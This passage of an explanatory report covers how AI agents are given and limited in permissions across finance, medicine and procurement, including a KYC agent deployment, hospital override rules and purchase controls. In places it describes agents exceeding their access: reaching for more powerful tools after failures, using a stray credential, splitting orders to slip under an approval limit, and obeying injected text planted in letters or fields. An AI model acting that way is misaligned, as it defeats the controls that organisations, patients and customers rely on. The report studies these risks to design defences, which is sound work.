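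These expectations mainly apply existing law to new products. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by the FCA and three other regulators, likewise addresses how existing law applies to personal agents. The FCA's separate collection of good practices from October creates no new expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). New rules may follow from the Mills Review, a July 2026 report on AI in retail finance. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review proposes giving each agent a verifiable identity and, as a separate requirement, letting consumers grant it "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority".

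Singapore has gone further towards a technical design. In July, its central bank (the Monetary Authority of Singapore, or MAS) and a group of financial companies published a white paper on safeguards for agents. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that before an agent carries out each action, software checks the proposed action against the agent's mandate and risk limits and records it. Companies have tried the design in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews, but it is a voluntary industry framework.

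MAS followed in October with guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. As supervisory expectations, they carry more weight than a white paper. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* says that institutions should meet some of them from October 2027 and the rest by October 2028, and that MAS will consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* adds that risk assessments should consider how much autonomy a system has, and that credit decisions need stricter controls than tasks such as proofreading emails.

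The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, finished its recommendations in October. It wants banks to define, based on risk, when an agent must get a person's approval. The board had earlier suggested treating AI systems as "synthetic employees", but InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that it dropped the idea. In the final version, the board says instead that agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A bank that followed the earlier suggestion might have given an agent an employee's role and all the access that comes with it.

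Few firms yet give agents much freedom. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2 per cent reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

### Checking customers' identities

Guda and colleagues describe a system of agents that acted with some independence. They helped deploy it to carry out "know your customer" checks for a US consumer credit product. In these checks, a lender verifies an applicant's identity. One agent coordinated four others, which checked identity documents, fetched data from credit bureaus, worked out which bank-transfer rules applied and decided whether the applicant needed extra verification. The coordinating agent then recommended passing the applicant, rejecting them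 or referring the case to a person.

At first, the lender's agents had far more access than they needed. They used service accounts because the lender's access system could describe an employee's duties but could not limit a credential to one agent's task. Access reviews found permissions that no role could justify. Nobody had found an agent abusing a tool, but the excess access was still a control failure because the lender could not show an auditor that the agents were unable to exceed their mandate.

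The researchers drew up five conditions, which they call control invariants, that every case should satisfy:

| Invariant | What it requires |
|---|---|
| C1. Case-bound continuity | Every tool call, policy lookup, model request and decision carries the same case number. |
| C2. Least-privilege tool access | An agent uses only the capabilities allowed for its role and workflow. |
| C3. Current-policy grounding | The agent applies the policy version that is approved and in effect. |
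| C4. Inference-boundary redaction | The model receives only extracted fields, with personal data removed or replaced by tokens. |
| C5. Decision-evidence reconstruction | An auditor can recover the whole basis for a decision from the case number. |

They write the least-privilege condition as follows:

> C₂(c) ≜ ∀e ∈ E_T(c) : cap(e) ∈ Allowed(role(e), wf(e))

Here c is a case and E_T(c) is the set of tool calls made in it. For each call e, cap(e) is the capability the agent used, role(e) is the agent's role and wf(e) is the workflow. The condition holds if every capability used is on the list allowed for that role in that workflow. For example, an agent whose role is to fetch credit reports could fetch one during an identity check but could not raise the applicant's credit limit.

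### The gate before each tool

The lender treated the layer that carries tool calls as its enforcement point. The paper's reference algorithm for that layer handles each call in five steps:

1. Attach the case number, a hash of the input and a reference to the policy being applied.
2. Check that this agent may use this capability of this tool in this case.
3. Check that the data may cross to wherever the tool will process it.
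4. Check that the policy is valid.
5. Record the call, run the tool, and then record hashes of the input and the result.

If a check fails, the software logs the failure and sends the case to a person. It also records each call before running the tool, so a crash partway through still leaves a record.

The model never sees the applicant's original documents. This leaves little room for planted instructions, but a malicious value in an extracted field can still get through. The researchers suggest an extra audit check that compares the factors behind a decision with those the policy calls for. It would detect an injection that led to a result contrary to policy, but not one that led to a wrong result consistent with the policy.

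About four in five cases finished the same day. The rest went to human reviewers and took up to a week. The previous mix of manual work and automated rules handled around 100 cases a day, with a median time of two to three days, so some applicants whose cases went to reviewers may have waited longer than before.

The improvement doesn't show what the permissions contributed, because most of it presumably came from automating the work. Guda and colleagues do argue that least privilege helps with speed, using this limit on the number of cases a system can handle:

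> T ≤ minⱼ (Rⱼ / dⱼ)

T is the number of cases per hour, Rⱼ is the number of calls per hour that outside service j accepts, and dⱼ is the number of calls each case makes to it. If a credit bureau accepts 600 calls an hour and each case makes two, the system can't handle more than 300 cases an hour. Removing unnecessary tools can reduce the calls per case. But C2 limits only which capabilities an agent uses, so an agent could still call a permitted tool fifty times. Guaranteeing the speed would also require a limit on the number of calls.

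The lender's operational and audit records are confidential, so outsiders can't check these results. The practitioners who worked on the deployment wrote the paper, and they give rounded proportions without the number of cases or the period covered. They have published a version of the software that anyone can test, but it runs on invented data and is not the lender's system. They also don't report how often attacks succeeded, so the deployment can't be compared with the simulated agents in FinVault.

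### What the theorem proves

Before the system saves a decision, another algorithm collects everything recorded under the case number and looks for gaps, missing evidence and broken conditions. It returns "complete" only if it finds no problem. Otherwise, the case goes to a person. Guda and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions:

> result(c) = COMPLETE ⇔ C₁(c) ∧ C₂(c) ∧ C₃(c) ∧ C₄(c) ∧ C₅(c)

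The algorithm returns "complete" for every case that satisfies all five conditions and for no others. An auditor could therefore use the case number to check whether the system followed its own rules, without reading unrelated logs.

The most important assumption is that no tool call bypasses the gate. If a developer writes a script that contacts the credit bureau directly, the call is never recorded, so the algorithm detects no gap and may certify a case that broke the least-privilege condition. The researchers regard this as the main way the guarantee would fail in practice. Calls to the model must also go through the recorded path.

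The theorem also assumes that administrators assign roles correctly, policy records are accurate, the software recognises personal data, and nobody can rewrite the log. If an administrator gives an agent too broad a role, every use of the excess access still satisfies C2.

The proof is less surprising than it may sound, because the algorithm tests roughly the same conditions that define compliance. The proof is useful because it makes explicit what the software must record and which assumptions the lender must ensure by other means. Like a signed permission, it doesn't show that a decision was right, so a lender can document a case well and still wrongly reject the applicant.

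### What went wrong

In the most serious failure, the agents kept applying an old policy until a person approved its replacement for their use. The lender's compliance team had already removed an extra verification step for applicants above a certain credit score, so the agents put customers through checks they no longer needed. Internal audit found the problem, which the agents' own monitoring had missed.

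The paper attributes the delay to the approval step, but elsewhere describes this step as part of the remedy introduced after the failure. Either way, the theorem might not have helped, because the old policy would have passed the check for C3 if it was still marked as approved and had no end date. Guda and colleagues propose using the dates set by the compliance team and sending cases to a person whenever a newer version of the policy is awaiting approval. This would stop the agents from applying an outdated rule, but could create a backlog each time a policy changed.

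The lender also had to rebuild its tools. Their original logs were good enough for fixing bugs, but the entries had no case numbers, so an auditor starting from a rejected application could not find the calls that led to it. The lender then required a case number for every call, which let internal audit trace any case but meant changing and retesting every existing tool. A company that requires case numbers when it first commissions its tools would avoid most of this expense.

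The remaining problem affected people who never reached the agents. The product required two-factor authentication through both a mobile number and an email address, and about one in nine legitimate applicants had only one that worked. Many had lost access to an old email account. The system could not serve them even if they were creditworthy. The lender considered a separate route but decided that it would cost too much, and that accepting a single channel would be unsafe.

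The same-day figure leaves these people out. If one in nine applicants were excluded and four in five of the rest finished the same day, then about 71 per cent of all applicants did so.

A rule that refuses whenever evidence is missing protects the lender from impostors, but it also turns away honest customers who can't produce the evidence. US law gives them no clear remedy. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B removed the "effects test", under which a neutral requirement could count as discrimination because of its effect on a protected group. State laws may still allow such claims.

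## How are agents given permissions in medicine?

Hospitals let staff override some access refusals and review the overrides afterwards, because a wrong refusal can harm a patient within minutes. If the system withholds an unconscious patient's allergy list, for example, a doctor could give the wrong drug. A lender that wrongly turns down an applicant can reopen the case the next day. Letting staff override refusals conflicts with default deny, and it raises the question of whether an agent should ever be allowed to do the same.

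### What US privacy law requires

The main US law on the privacy of health records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its rules bind health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. One set of these rules, the Security Rule, comes close to default deny. eCFR's *Technical safeguards* requires an organisation to allow access to electronic health information only to people or "software programs" to which it has granted access rights. The wording dates from 2003, long before AI agents, but an agent is a software program and so needs to be granted those rights.

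The organisation must also give each user a unique name or number, verify the identity of anyone who seeks access, and record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data. These duties are hard to meet when an agent uses a nurse's login.

These provisions don't specify how narrow a grant must be. That limit comes from the "minimum necessary" standard in HIPAA's Privacy Rule. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains that organisations must take reasonable steps to limit the information they use, disclose or request to what the purpose requires. The standard does not apply when a healthcare provider requests or receives information for treatment, so a hospital can send a patient's whole record to a surgeon elsewhere without first working out which pages the surgeon needs.

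This exception covers only disclosures and requests, so it doesn't permit a hospital to give its own agent every record. For internal use, the hospital must still have a policy that identifies who needs access, to what kinds of information and under what conditions. The hospital may give doctors and nurses the entire record, but it must state this explicitly in the policy and justify it. It would struggle to justify giving psychiatric notes to an agent that books appointments.

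The same request can also fall inside or outside the exception depending on its purpose. The exception probably applies if an agent asks another hospital for a record so that a doctor can treat the patient, but it does not apply if the agent asks for the record to prepare a bill. An agent's permission should therefore state a purpose, and the agent should not choose that purpose itself.

HHS considered widening the exception to cover care coordination for individual patients, such as an insurer arranging home visits after an operation, but left this out of the final rule it published on 19 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *HIPAA Privacy Final Rule Changes*. Public comments had persuaded the department that the change would reduce confidence in the privacy of health information, according to National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*. An insurer's care-coordination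 agent must therefore keep to the minimum necessary. Organisations have until 19 July 2027 to comply with the rest of the new rule.

A stricter Security Rule, which HHS proposed in January 2025, is much less certain. Becker's Hospital Review's *The hospital cyber crackdown explained* says it would require multifactor authentication, segmented networks and, in most cases, encryption. Organisations would also lose most of their freedom to opt out of safeguards they consider unreasonable for their circumstances. According to TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates*, HHS received about 4,700 comments, and the head of its civil rights office said a year later that the office had not decided which proposals to adopt, if any.

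The department has since moved the planned date from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). In November, the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) still gave July 2027 as the earliest date. For now, a hospital that deploys an agent must meet the existing rule.

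### Turning a permission into a scope

A hospital has to turn "read this patient's laboratory results" into something its software can check. Many record systems use FHIR, a standard format and interface for health data, together with SMART on FHIR, which adds OAuth permissions. In version 2 of SMART, the permission can be written in shortened form as:

```
patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory
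```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| patient/ | One patient's records. The server identifies the patient separately when it issues the token. |
| Observation | Measurements and findings |
| .rs | Read and search, but not create, update or delete |
| ?category=laboratory | Laboratory results only |

This is a considerable improvement on version 1, where the nearest equivalent, "patient/Observation.read", also covered blood pressure, smoking history and questionnaire answers. The user's own limits still apply, so the scope cannot give an agent access to records that its user isn't allowed to see.

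A SMART scope that covers all laboratory results is too coarse for many tasks. An agent that needs last week's potassium result also gets HIV, pregnancy and genetic tests from any year. SMART allows a scope to include other search conditions, but record systems don't have to support them. The scope also can't specify a purpose, so an agent could use the same token for treatment and for billing.

Results are often also copied into letters and clinical notes, and the laboratory category does not cover these copies. If a hospital lets an agent read notes, the agent can also read any test results a doctor has typed into them.

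Scopes that begin with "user/" are broader and cover every patient whose records the user may see. The "offline_access" scope lets a program keep renewing its access after the user is no longer online. An agent with both has ongoing access to perhaps thousands of records. Scopes for writing are even riskier, since permission to create a medication order doesn't limit the dose.

A hospital can deal with most of this by putting its own decision point in front of the record system. The scope sets the outer limit on the agent's access, and the decision point checks each request against the agent's current task, the patient's appointment and the dates of the results.

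### When refusing a record can harm a patient

HIPAA requires organisations to have a procedure for obtaining necessary health information in an emergency. Many hospitals use an override called "break the glass". Users see a warning that they lack permission and enter a reason, and the software then opens the record and logs the access for review.

The argument for overrides is that nobody can write rules in advance for everything that happens in a hospital. For example, a patient may collapse in the wrong ward, or a specialist from another department may be nearby. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules and that in a crisis, having information available matters more than privacy.

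*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) found that overrides, which are supposed to be rare, were routine in a Norwegian hospital system. Staff had a basic set of rights that they could extend temporarily when needed, and an administrator could later check whether each extension was justified. In one month, staff extended their rights more than 295,000 times. About 43 per cent of the 12,258 users used the override, and they opened the records of about 54 per cent of 99,352 patients this way.

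At one minute per override, checking that month's log would have taken about 4,900 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 30 people. Reviewers would have learned little from many of the entries, because staff had picked a ready-made reason or typed something uninformative. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible.

These figures suggest that staff used the override to do their jobs because their ordinary permissions did not fit the work. They don't show that staff were prying. The informative reasons helped the researchers identify which permissions were missing. For example, if physiotherapists keep overriding the system to read surgeons' notes, the hospital can give them permission to read those notes and avoid thousands of override entries in the log.

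Better rules reduce the problem but may not remove it. Another hospital based its rules on a study of its users, and asked for a reason only when someone didn't meet them. Users could skip the question in 85 per cent of 20.5 million accesses, but about three million still required a reason.

The Norwegian guidance *Fact sheet 14 Access control* bases access to a patient's record on a documented decision to treat that patient. Doctors can open the record because they are involved in the patient's care, not because of their job title. Emergency access must appear explicitly in the record. Tying access to treatment also works well for agents, because a hospital can end an agent's access when the treatment ends.

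To make the review manageable, Fabbri and LeFevre's *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) proposed software that searches a hospital's data for a reason behind each access, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor who opened the file. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that such explanations covered more than 94 per cent of accesses. Reviewers could then concentrate on the unexplained accesses.

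That figure may not apply to overrides, since people tend to need an override when the expected connection to the patient isn't on record. An explanation also doesn't prove that an access was proper. If a nurse treated a neighbour on Monday and looked up the neighbour's old test results out of curiosity on Tuesday, the software would still find a connection.

A hospital can also respond sooner. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) describes emailing, texting or phoning a responsible person as soon as someone overrides a refusal.

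*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a narrower override that opens only the records relevant to the emergency. For a suspected heart attack, it might open heart tests, medicines and allergies but not notes from a fertility clinic. This protects privacy if the system identifies the emergency correctly. If the chest pain has another cause, the override might hide the record that explains it, so doctors would need a quick way to request other records.

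### Should an agent ever hold an override?

Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious patient who works at the hospital. The hospital gives employees' records extra protection, so when an agent tries to prepare a summary for the emergency team, the access system blocks the agent.

The argument for giving the agent an override is that the team needs the summary now, and reading a long record by hand takes time. If the agent is refused, someone may also lend it a doctor's login, which gives it the same access without a proper record. An agent could leave a better audit trail than a person, because the software could require it to cite the admission record and list every document it read. That would be more useful to an auditor than a hurried entry of "patient care".

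But overrides for staff depend heavily on deterrence, because the review comes after the disclosure and protects the patient mainly by discouraging misuse beforehand. A doctor who opens a celebrity's file knows that someone may ask why, and could lose a job or a licence over the answer, whereas an agent has no job or licence to lose.

An attacker can also supply the reason for an override, for example by planting a false statement in a referral letter that a patient is in danger and the agent must open a relative's file. The agent might then record a justification that is detailed and plausible but completely false. Even without an attacker, an agent might use its override whenever an ordinary request failed, just as models in Yang, Bu and colleagues' tests often turned to more powerful tools after a failure.

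Agents' speed makes all of this worse. More than 5,000 Norwegian hospital staff made 295,000 overrides in a month. A single agent making one per second would reach that number in under three and a half days.

These objections are strong enough that an agent should not hold a general override. In the emergency room, a doctor can instead use the override to let the agent read one patient's record for the next hour. This takes the team a few seconds and leaves a person responsible for the decision. HIPAA doesn't prevent this, because it requires the hospital to have an emergency procedure but doesn't require every program to be able to use it.

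The case for letting an agent override its permissions is stronger when no clinician is present, but a hospital can still cover foreseeable emergencies with ordinary permissions. For example, an agent that monitors a patient's heart at home might detect a cardiac arrest at night, and the ambulance crew would need the patient's list of medicines. The hospital can write a permission in advance that lets the agent send this patient's medicines and allergies to the ambulance service if the monitor reports an arrest. The decision point should take the alarm directly from the monitor, so that planted text can't trigger this permission.

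Some emergencies will not match any permission written in advance, and an agent without an override will then have to find a person, a delay that could harm the patient. Hospitals should count these cases, because the argument against giving agents an override would be weaker if such delays proved common and serious.

Hospitals also need to plan for a failure of the permission service. An agent can be denied access until the service recovers, but clinicians have to keep treating patients, so they need another way to reach the records, such as a read-only copy on a separate system that agents can't use.

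### Who may sign a prescription?

Prescribing is the clearest example of an explicit grant in medicine, and US rules are strictest for controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has allowed electronic prescriptions for these drugs since 2010, under rules that separate preparing a prescription from signing it:

1. The prescriber, or someone working for the prescriber, enters the details.
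2. The software shows the prescriber the patient's name and the drug, strength, quantity and directions.
3. The prescriber marks the prescription as ready to sign.
4. The prescriber signs by presenting two of three kinds of evidence: something known, such as a password; a physical feature, such as a fingerprint; or a separate device.

Only the prescriber may complete the last step. Prescribers must not share their passwords or let anyone else use their devices, and the DEA can suspend or revoke the registration of prescribers who fail to protect either. Two people must set up the software to let someone sign, so one administrator can't add a new signer alone.

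The DEA's rules call the person who enters the prescription details an "agent", an older legal term for someone authorised to act for another. This use of the word does not settle whether an AI agent may do the same work. If it may, it could draft a prescription, but the prescriber would still have to sign it. Giving the AI agent the prescriber's password and device would break the rules, even if it had chosen the drug well.

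This signature covers only the specific contents being signed, like European banks' payment codes. But the prescriber can sign several prescriptions for one patient at once, and a tired doctor might approve an agent's drafts without reading them.

Utah is testing the opposite arrangement, in which AI issues some prescriptions without a doctor's signature on each one. It first let a company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. A renewal is relatively safe to delegate because a clinician has already chosen the medicine. On 5 October 2026 the state went further with a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin, and that supervision loosens as it sees more patients:

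| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The list of treatments the agent can prescribe stays the same as physicians reduce their supervision. This is a sensible way to introduce an agent because the harm it can do stays limited even after physicians stop checking every decision. Software outside the model should enforce the list, for example by rejecting prescriptions for any other drug before they reach a pharmacy. The agent could still prescribe a listed drug for a rash that isn't acne, or rely on a patient's untruthful answers.

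The number of patients matters less than what the physicians find. If they see no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious error, it could be as high as about 0.6 per cent. Those rates may be acceptable for acne creams but would be alarming for opioids. The schedule also needs a rule for returning to full review if errors appear.

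### Nine agents at a healthcare company

Most agents in healthcare don't prescribe anything, but they may still be able to reach systems that hold patient data. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a technology company that serves large hospital networks. They ran on OpenClaw, the same framework as the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. Maiti is vice-president of trust at the healthcare company Commure and runs a security firm.

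An audit on 11 March 2026 found four serious problems on three of the nine machines:

- One machine's start-up file contained 12 keys, including keys to a code repository and an AI model service.
- The same machine also had a settings file of stored credentials that any program on it could read.
- A second machine had a settings file with the same fault.
- A third machine's start-up file contained a key to the AI model service.

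The company fixed all four that day, but some less serious problems with scattered credentials remained open. An agent on one of these machines could have found a key and used it, as the PocketOS agent did.

Another agent, called Tony, carried out the audit. It could log in to all nine machines and change their settings, so an attacker who took it over could have done the same. The company recorded Tony's activity in logs that Tony couldn't alter, but this would help investigators more than it would prevent damage. Maiti suggests using ordinary scanning programs instead, or separating the power to find problems from the power to fix them. A scanning program seems better for a task as simple as checking who can read a file.

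Maiti's full design has four layers. It isolates each agent from the machine it runs on, keeps credentials in a proxy, limits each agent to a list of approved network destinations, and labels untrusted text so the model is less likely to obey it. Research and development agents, for instance, could contact only an AI model provider, a code repository and a project-management service. Maiti regards the labelling as the weakest layer because it depends on the model following instructions.

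In March the move to this design was still planned. The machines in use had firewalls, logs of outgoing connections and some filtering of web addresses, but they still stored credentials in files and had no list of approved destinations for each agent. The paper describes a 90-day deployment, but its dated steps run only from 3 February to 11 March.

The claim that the design covers nine of the eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos* should be treated with caution, because Maiti matched each case to a layer that should help but did not report repeating the attacks against the finished system. The nine also include a case in which agents helped each other solve a problem and no defence was needed. Maiti claims in the abstract that the design covers all eleven cases, but places one outside its scope in the body of the paper.

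Some of the matches look doubtful. The design relies partly on a list of approved destinations to prevent a leak like the one involving 124 emails, but the list for operations agents includes the messaging services Slack and Telegram. A tricked agent could send patient data through either. The design also has no layer that limits which patients' records an agent may read. Maiti recognises that agents with database access need row- and column-level restrictions, but a hospital would have to add those itself.

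## How are agents given permissions in procurement?

Companies and public bodies usually divide a purchase into steps and give adjacent steps to different people, a practice called separation of duties. Anyone who wants to steal through a fake purchase then needs an accomplice, and a second person has a chance to notice honest mistakes.

An AI agent can do useful work at every step, but no single agent should hold two adjacent ones. A hospital buying gloves might divide the work like this:

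| Step | What an agent could do | Risk if the same agent also takes the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ask for gloves when stock runs low | It approves purchases that nobody needs. |
| Approval | Approve small, routine requests under fixed rules | It approves one supplier and price, then orders at another. |
| Order | Send the approved order to the supplier | It orders goods that never arrive and records them as delivered. |
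| Receipt | Record deliveries from the warehouse scanners | It changes the delivery record to fit an inflated invoice. |
| Invoice | Compare the invoice with the order and the delivery | It accepts a false invoice and pays it. |
| Payment | Pay accepted invoices to the account on file | – |

A decision point can enforce this if it records which agent carried out each step of each purchase:

> actor(p, k) ≠ actor(p, k + 1)

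Here p is a purchase and k is a step number. The agent that requested the gloves may still approve another agent's request for printer paper. A company can add other forbidden pairs, such as choosing a supplier and paying it.

Separate logins don't make two agents independent, because a fraudulent invoice that fools one may well fool the other. For large purchases, at least one check should therefore come from a person or from fixed rules. The decision point should also count an agent and its sub-agents as one actor, so that an agent can't create its own approver.

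### Matching the order, the delivery and the invoice

Before paying an invoice, many companies compare it with the order and the delivery record, a check accountants call a three-way match. Suppose the hospital orders 100 boxes of gloves at 9 dollars each, 80 boxes arrive, and the supplier sends an invoice for 900 dollars. The invoice matches the order but not the delivery, so the software holds the payment. The hospital owes only 720 dollars for the boxes it received.

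A language model may help read the invoice, but ordinary software can compare the three records. The comparison is useful only if the records come from different sources, because an agent that can edit two of them can make all three match.

Companies often accept small differences, for example to allow for rounding or freight charges. If the hospital accepts differences of up to 2 per cent, a supplier that discovers this can overcharge by 1.9 per cent on every invoice. The software should therefore check each invoice and also add up the differences for each supplier.

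A three-way match doesn't show whether the hospital needed the gloves or paid a fair price. It also doesn't normally check the supplier's bank account. A fraudster who persuades an agent to change the account number can collect the payment for a genuine order, delivery and invoice. Later payments will go to the same account until the real supplier complains.

Changing bank details therefore needs its own permission, and an agent that reads invoices or suppliers' emails shouldn't have it. That agent can report a supplier's request for a change. A person should then call the supplier on a number already on file, not one given in the message, and a second person should approve the change. The hospital can also include the account number in each signed payment permission.

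### Three orders of 9,000 dollars

Suppose the hospital requires a manager's approval for any order over $10,000. An agent needs $27,000 worth of equipment and places three $9,000 orders with the same supplier. The agent may have tried smaller orders because the system refused the full one for its size, without intending fraud.

A check on each order alone asks only whether its amount, a, is at most 10,000 dollars, and all three orders pass. To catch the split, the decision point has to add earlier orders:

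> allow(a) ⇔ a + Σaᵢ ≤ 10,000

The sum Σaᵢ covers all orders the hospital's agents have placed with that supplier in, say, the past 30 days. If an order would take the total over the limit, the system escalates it to a manager.

| Order | Check on this order alone | Total including this order | Check on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 dollars on Monday | Allow | 9,000 dollars | Allow |
| 9,000 dollars on Tuesday | Allow | 18,000 dollars | Escalate |
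| 9,000 dollars on Wednesday | Allow | 27,000 dollars, if the manager approved Tuesday's order | Escalate |

The decision point must keep a record of each order's supplier, amount, time and status. Orders awaiting delivery count towards the total, but cancelled orders do not. The software must check the total and reserve the new amount in a single step. Otherwise, two orders that arrive together could both be approved before either is added to the total. If the record is unavailable, the system should refuse the order.

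The hospital also has to choose which orders to add together. A total for each supplier catches a purchase split between agents, but a supplier may trade under several names, and an agent could divide the purchase among several suppliers. The hospital could group related companies and keep another total for each type of equipment. It should also keep a yearly total, because an agent could wait until the 30 days are over before ordering the rest.

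Each added limit on total spending stops more ordinary purchases for approval. A hospital that spends $9,000 a week with one caterer would need approval almost every week. Its manager could instead approve a standing permission for that caterer, with a separate monthly limit.

When the system escalates Tuesday's order, it should also show the manager Monday's order, because a running total doesn't show why the agent placed a second one. The manager can then judge whether the agent split one purchase or the hospital had two separate needs. US federal purchasing rules forbid officials to break up a purchase merely to stay under a threshold.

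### Must the buyer honour an unauthorised order?

A permission check can stop an order from reaching the supplier. If a bug or a badly set limit lets the order through, the supplier may already have a contract by the time anyone notices. Whether the buyer must honour it depends partly on whether the buyer is a government.

Lawyers distinguish actual authority, which a principal has given its representative, from apparent authority. A company's representative has apparent authority when the company's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the representative may act for it. If a company has paid for every order its purchasing agent has placed for a year, and the agent then exceeds a limit the supplier doesn't know about, the supplier has a good argument that the company must pay.

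The US government has more protection. In 1945, farmers in Idaho told the local committee of a government crop insurer that they were replanting 400 of their 460 acres of wheat. The committee said the whole crop was insurable. After a drought destroyed most of it, the insurer refused to pay because its published regulations excluded replanted wheat.

In *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four for the government insurer. It held that anyone who makes an arrangement with the government takes the risk that its representative lacks authority, even if the representative doesn't know the limits of that authority. The Court assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. Justice Jackson wrote in dissent that a farmer who read all the government's published rules "would never get time to plant any crops".

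The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main set of rules for US government purchases, applies the same principle. Its section *1.602-1 Authority* (2026) lets contracting officers, the officials who sign contracts, bind the government only within the authority delegated to them. They must receive their limits in writing, and information about those limits must be readily available to the public.

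The government is rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that nearly all federal agencies have adopted interim wording. By September the government had proposed eight of the 12 rules that will make the rewrite permanent, but had given no date for the final versions.

Under the interim wording in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, only contracting officers may sign contracts, and agencies must appoint them in writing. For very small purchases, agency heads are to delegate authority to employees or members of the armed forces who will use what they buy. An AI agent is neither, so although it could prepare a purchase, the wording provides no way to appoint it to make one.

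An agent could also cause trouble after a contracting officer has signed a contract. The officer may appoint a representative to help monitor the work, but the representative can't change the price, quantity or delivery terms. If an agent that monitors deliveries asks the supplier by email for 200 more boxes, the supplier may send goods that the government has no duty to buy.

| | US federal government | Private company |
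|---|---|---|
| What makes an order binding | Actual authority | Actual or apparent authority |
| An agent with a 10,000-dollar limit orders goods for 40,000 | The order normally does not bind the government, and the supplier may go unpaid. | The order may bind the company, even though it broke an internal rule. |
| What can happen next | An official with enough authority may approve the order afterwards. | The company may accept the order or try to negotiate a cancellation. |

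An unauthorised order can be ratified, or approved afterwards, only if the government received goods or some other benefit, the contract was otherwise proper, and the price is fair. Money must also have been available when the order was made, and a lawyer must agree to the payment. Under the US health department's acquisition rules, in *Subpart 301.6—Career Development, Contracting Authority, and Responsibilities*, some orders may not qualify, and employees responsible for them face disciplinary action.

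Even after the government pays, a seller may have to return the money. In *United States v. Zenith-Godley Company* (1961), a federal appeals court followed *Merrill* and upheld orders that butter sellers repay money a government corporation had paid them without authority.

Suppliers to the government therefore have a strong reason to ask an agent for evidence of its authority, and a signed permission could provide it. A private company has more reason to tell its suppliers about its agents' limits, since a supplier that knows an order is over the limit can hardly claim to have believed the agent was authorized to place it.

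### Contracts that no person reads

Apparent authority developed for people and companies that represent others. A court may instead treat an AI agent as a tool and its order as the buyer's own act. Laws on electronic contracts, which predate language models, often produce this result directly. According to a United Nations paper, a 2005 convention recognised automated contracting, and several countries' laws had done so well before then.

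The newest international text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting by UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law. The commission adopted it in July 2024 to support the use of automation, including AI, in international contracts (UN Information Service, 2024). The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on it without a vote that December (UN General Assembly, *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024). A model law is a template, so it has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

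The text covers systems that behave unpredictably as well as those that follow fixed rules. Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the two sides have agreed on another procedure. A buyer can't escape attribution solely because the result was unexpected.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives the buyer some protection. Suppose a small clinic's agent orders 9,000 boxes of gloves instead of 90. The supplier can't rely on the order if the clinic could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the clinic didn't expect it. Article 8 probably wouldn't protect the clinic if the agent ordered 120 boxes, because nothing about that order would alert the supplier.

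The freedom to agree on a procedure may be more useful. A company could agree with its suppliers that an order counts as its own only if it carries a valid signature from the company's decision point, so that the contract and the technical control apply the same rule. If an agent then bypassed the permission check and emailed a supplier directly, the email would not count as the company's order.

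### What a buyer signs under AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open protocol that Google announced in September 2025. It uses signed records, called mandates, to show that a buyer authorised an agent's purchase. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

There are two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the means of payment, and goes to the payment companies. A hash of the merchant's signed checkout links the two.

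When the buyer is present, the purchase has four main stages:

1. The agent fills a shopping cart, and the merchant signs its contents and price.
2. The buyer sees the cart and the payment on a trusted screen, which no language model may control, and signs both mandates.
3. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token.
4. The merchant and its payment processor make their own checks, complete the sale and return signed receipts.

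AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these companies to use fixed code for their checks, even if they also run agents:

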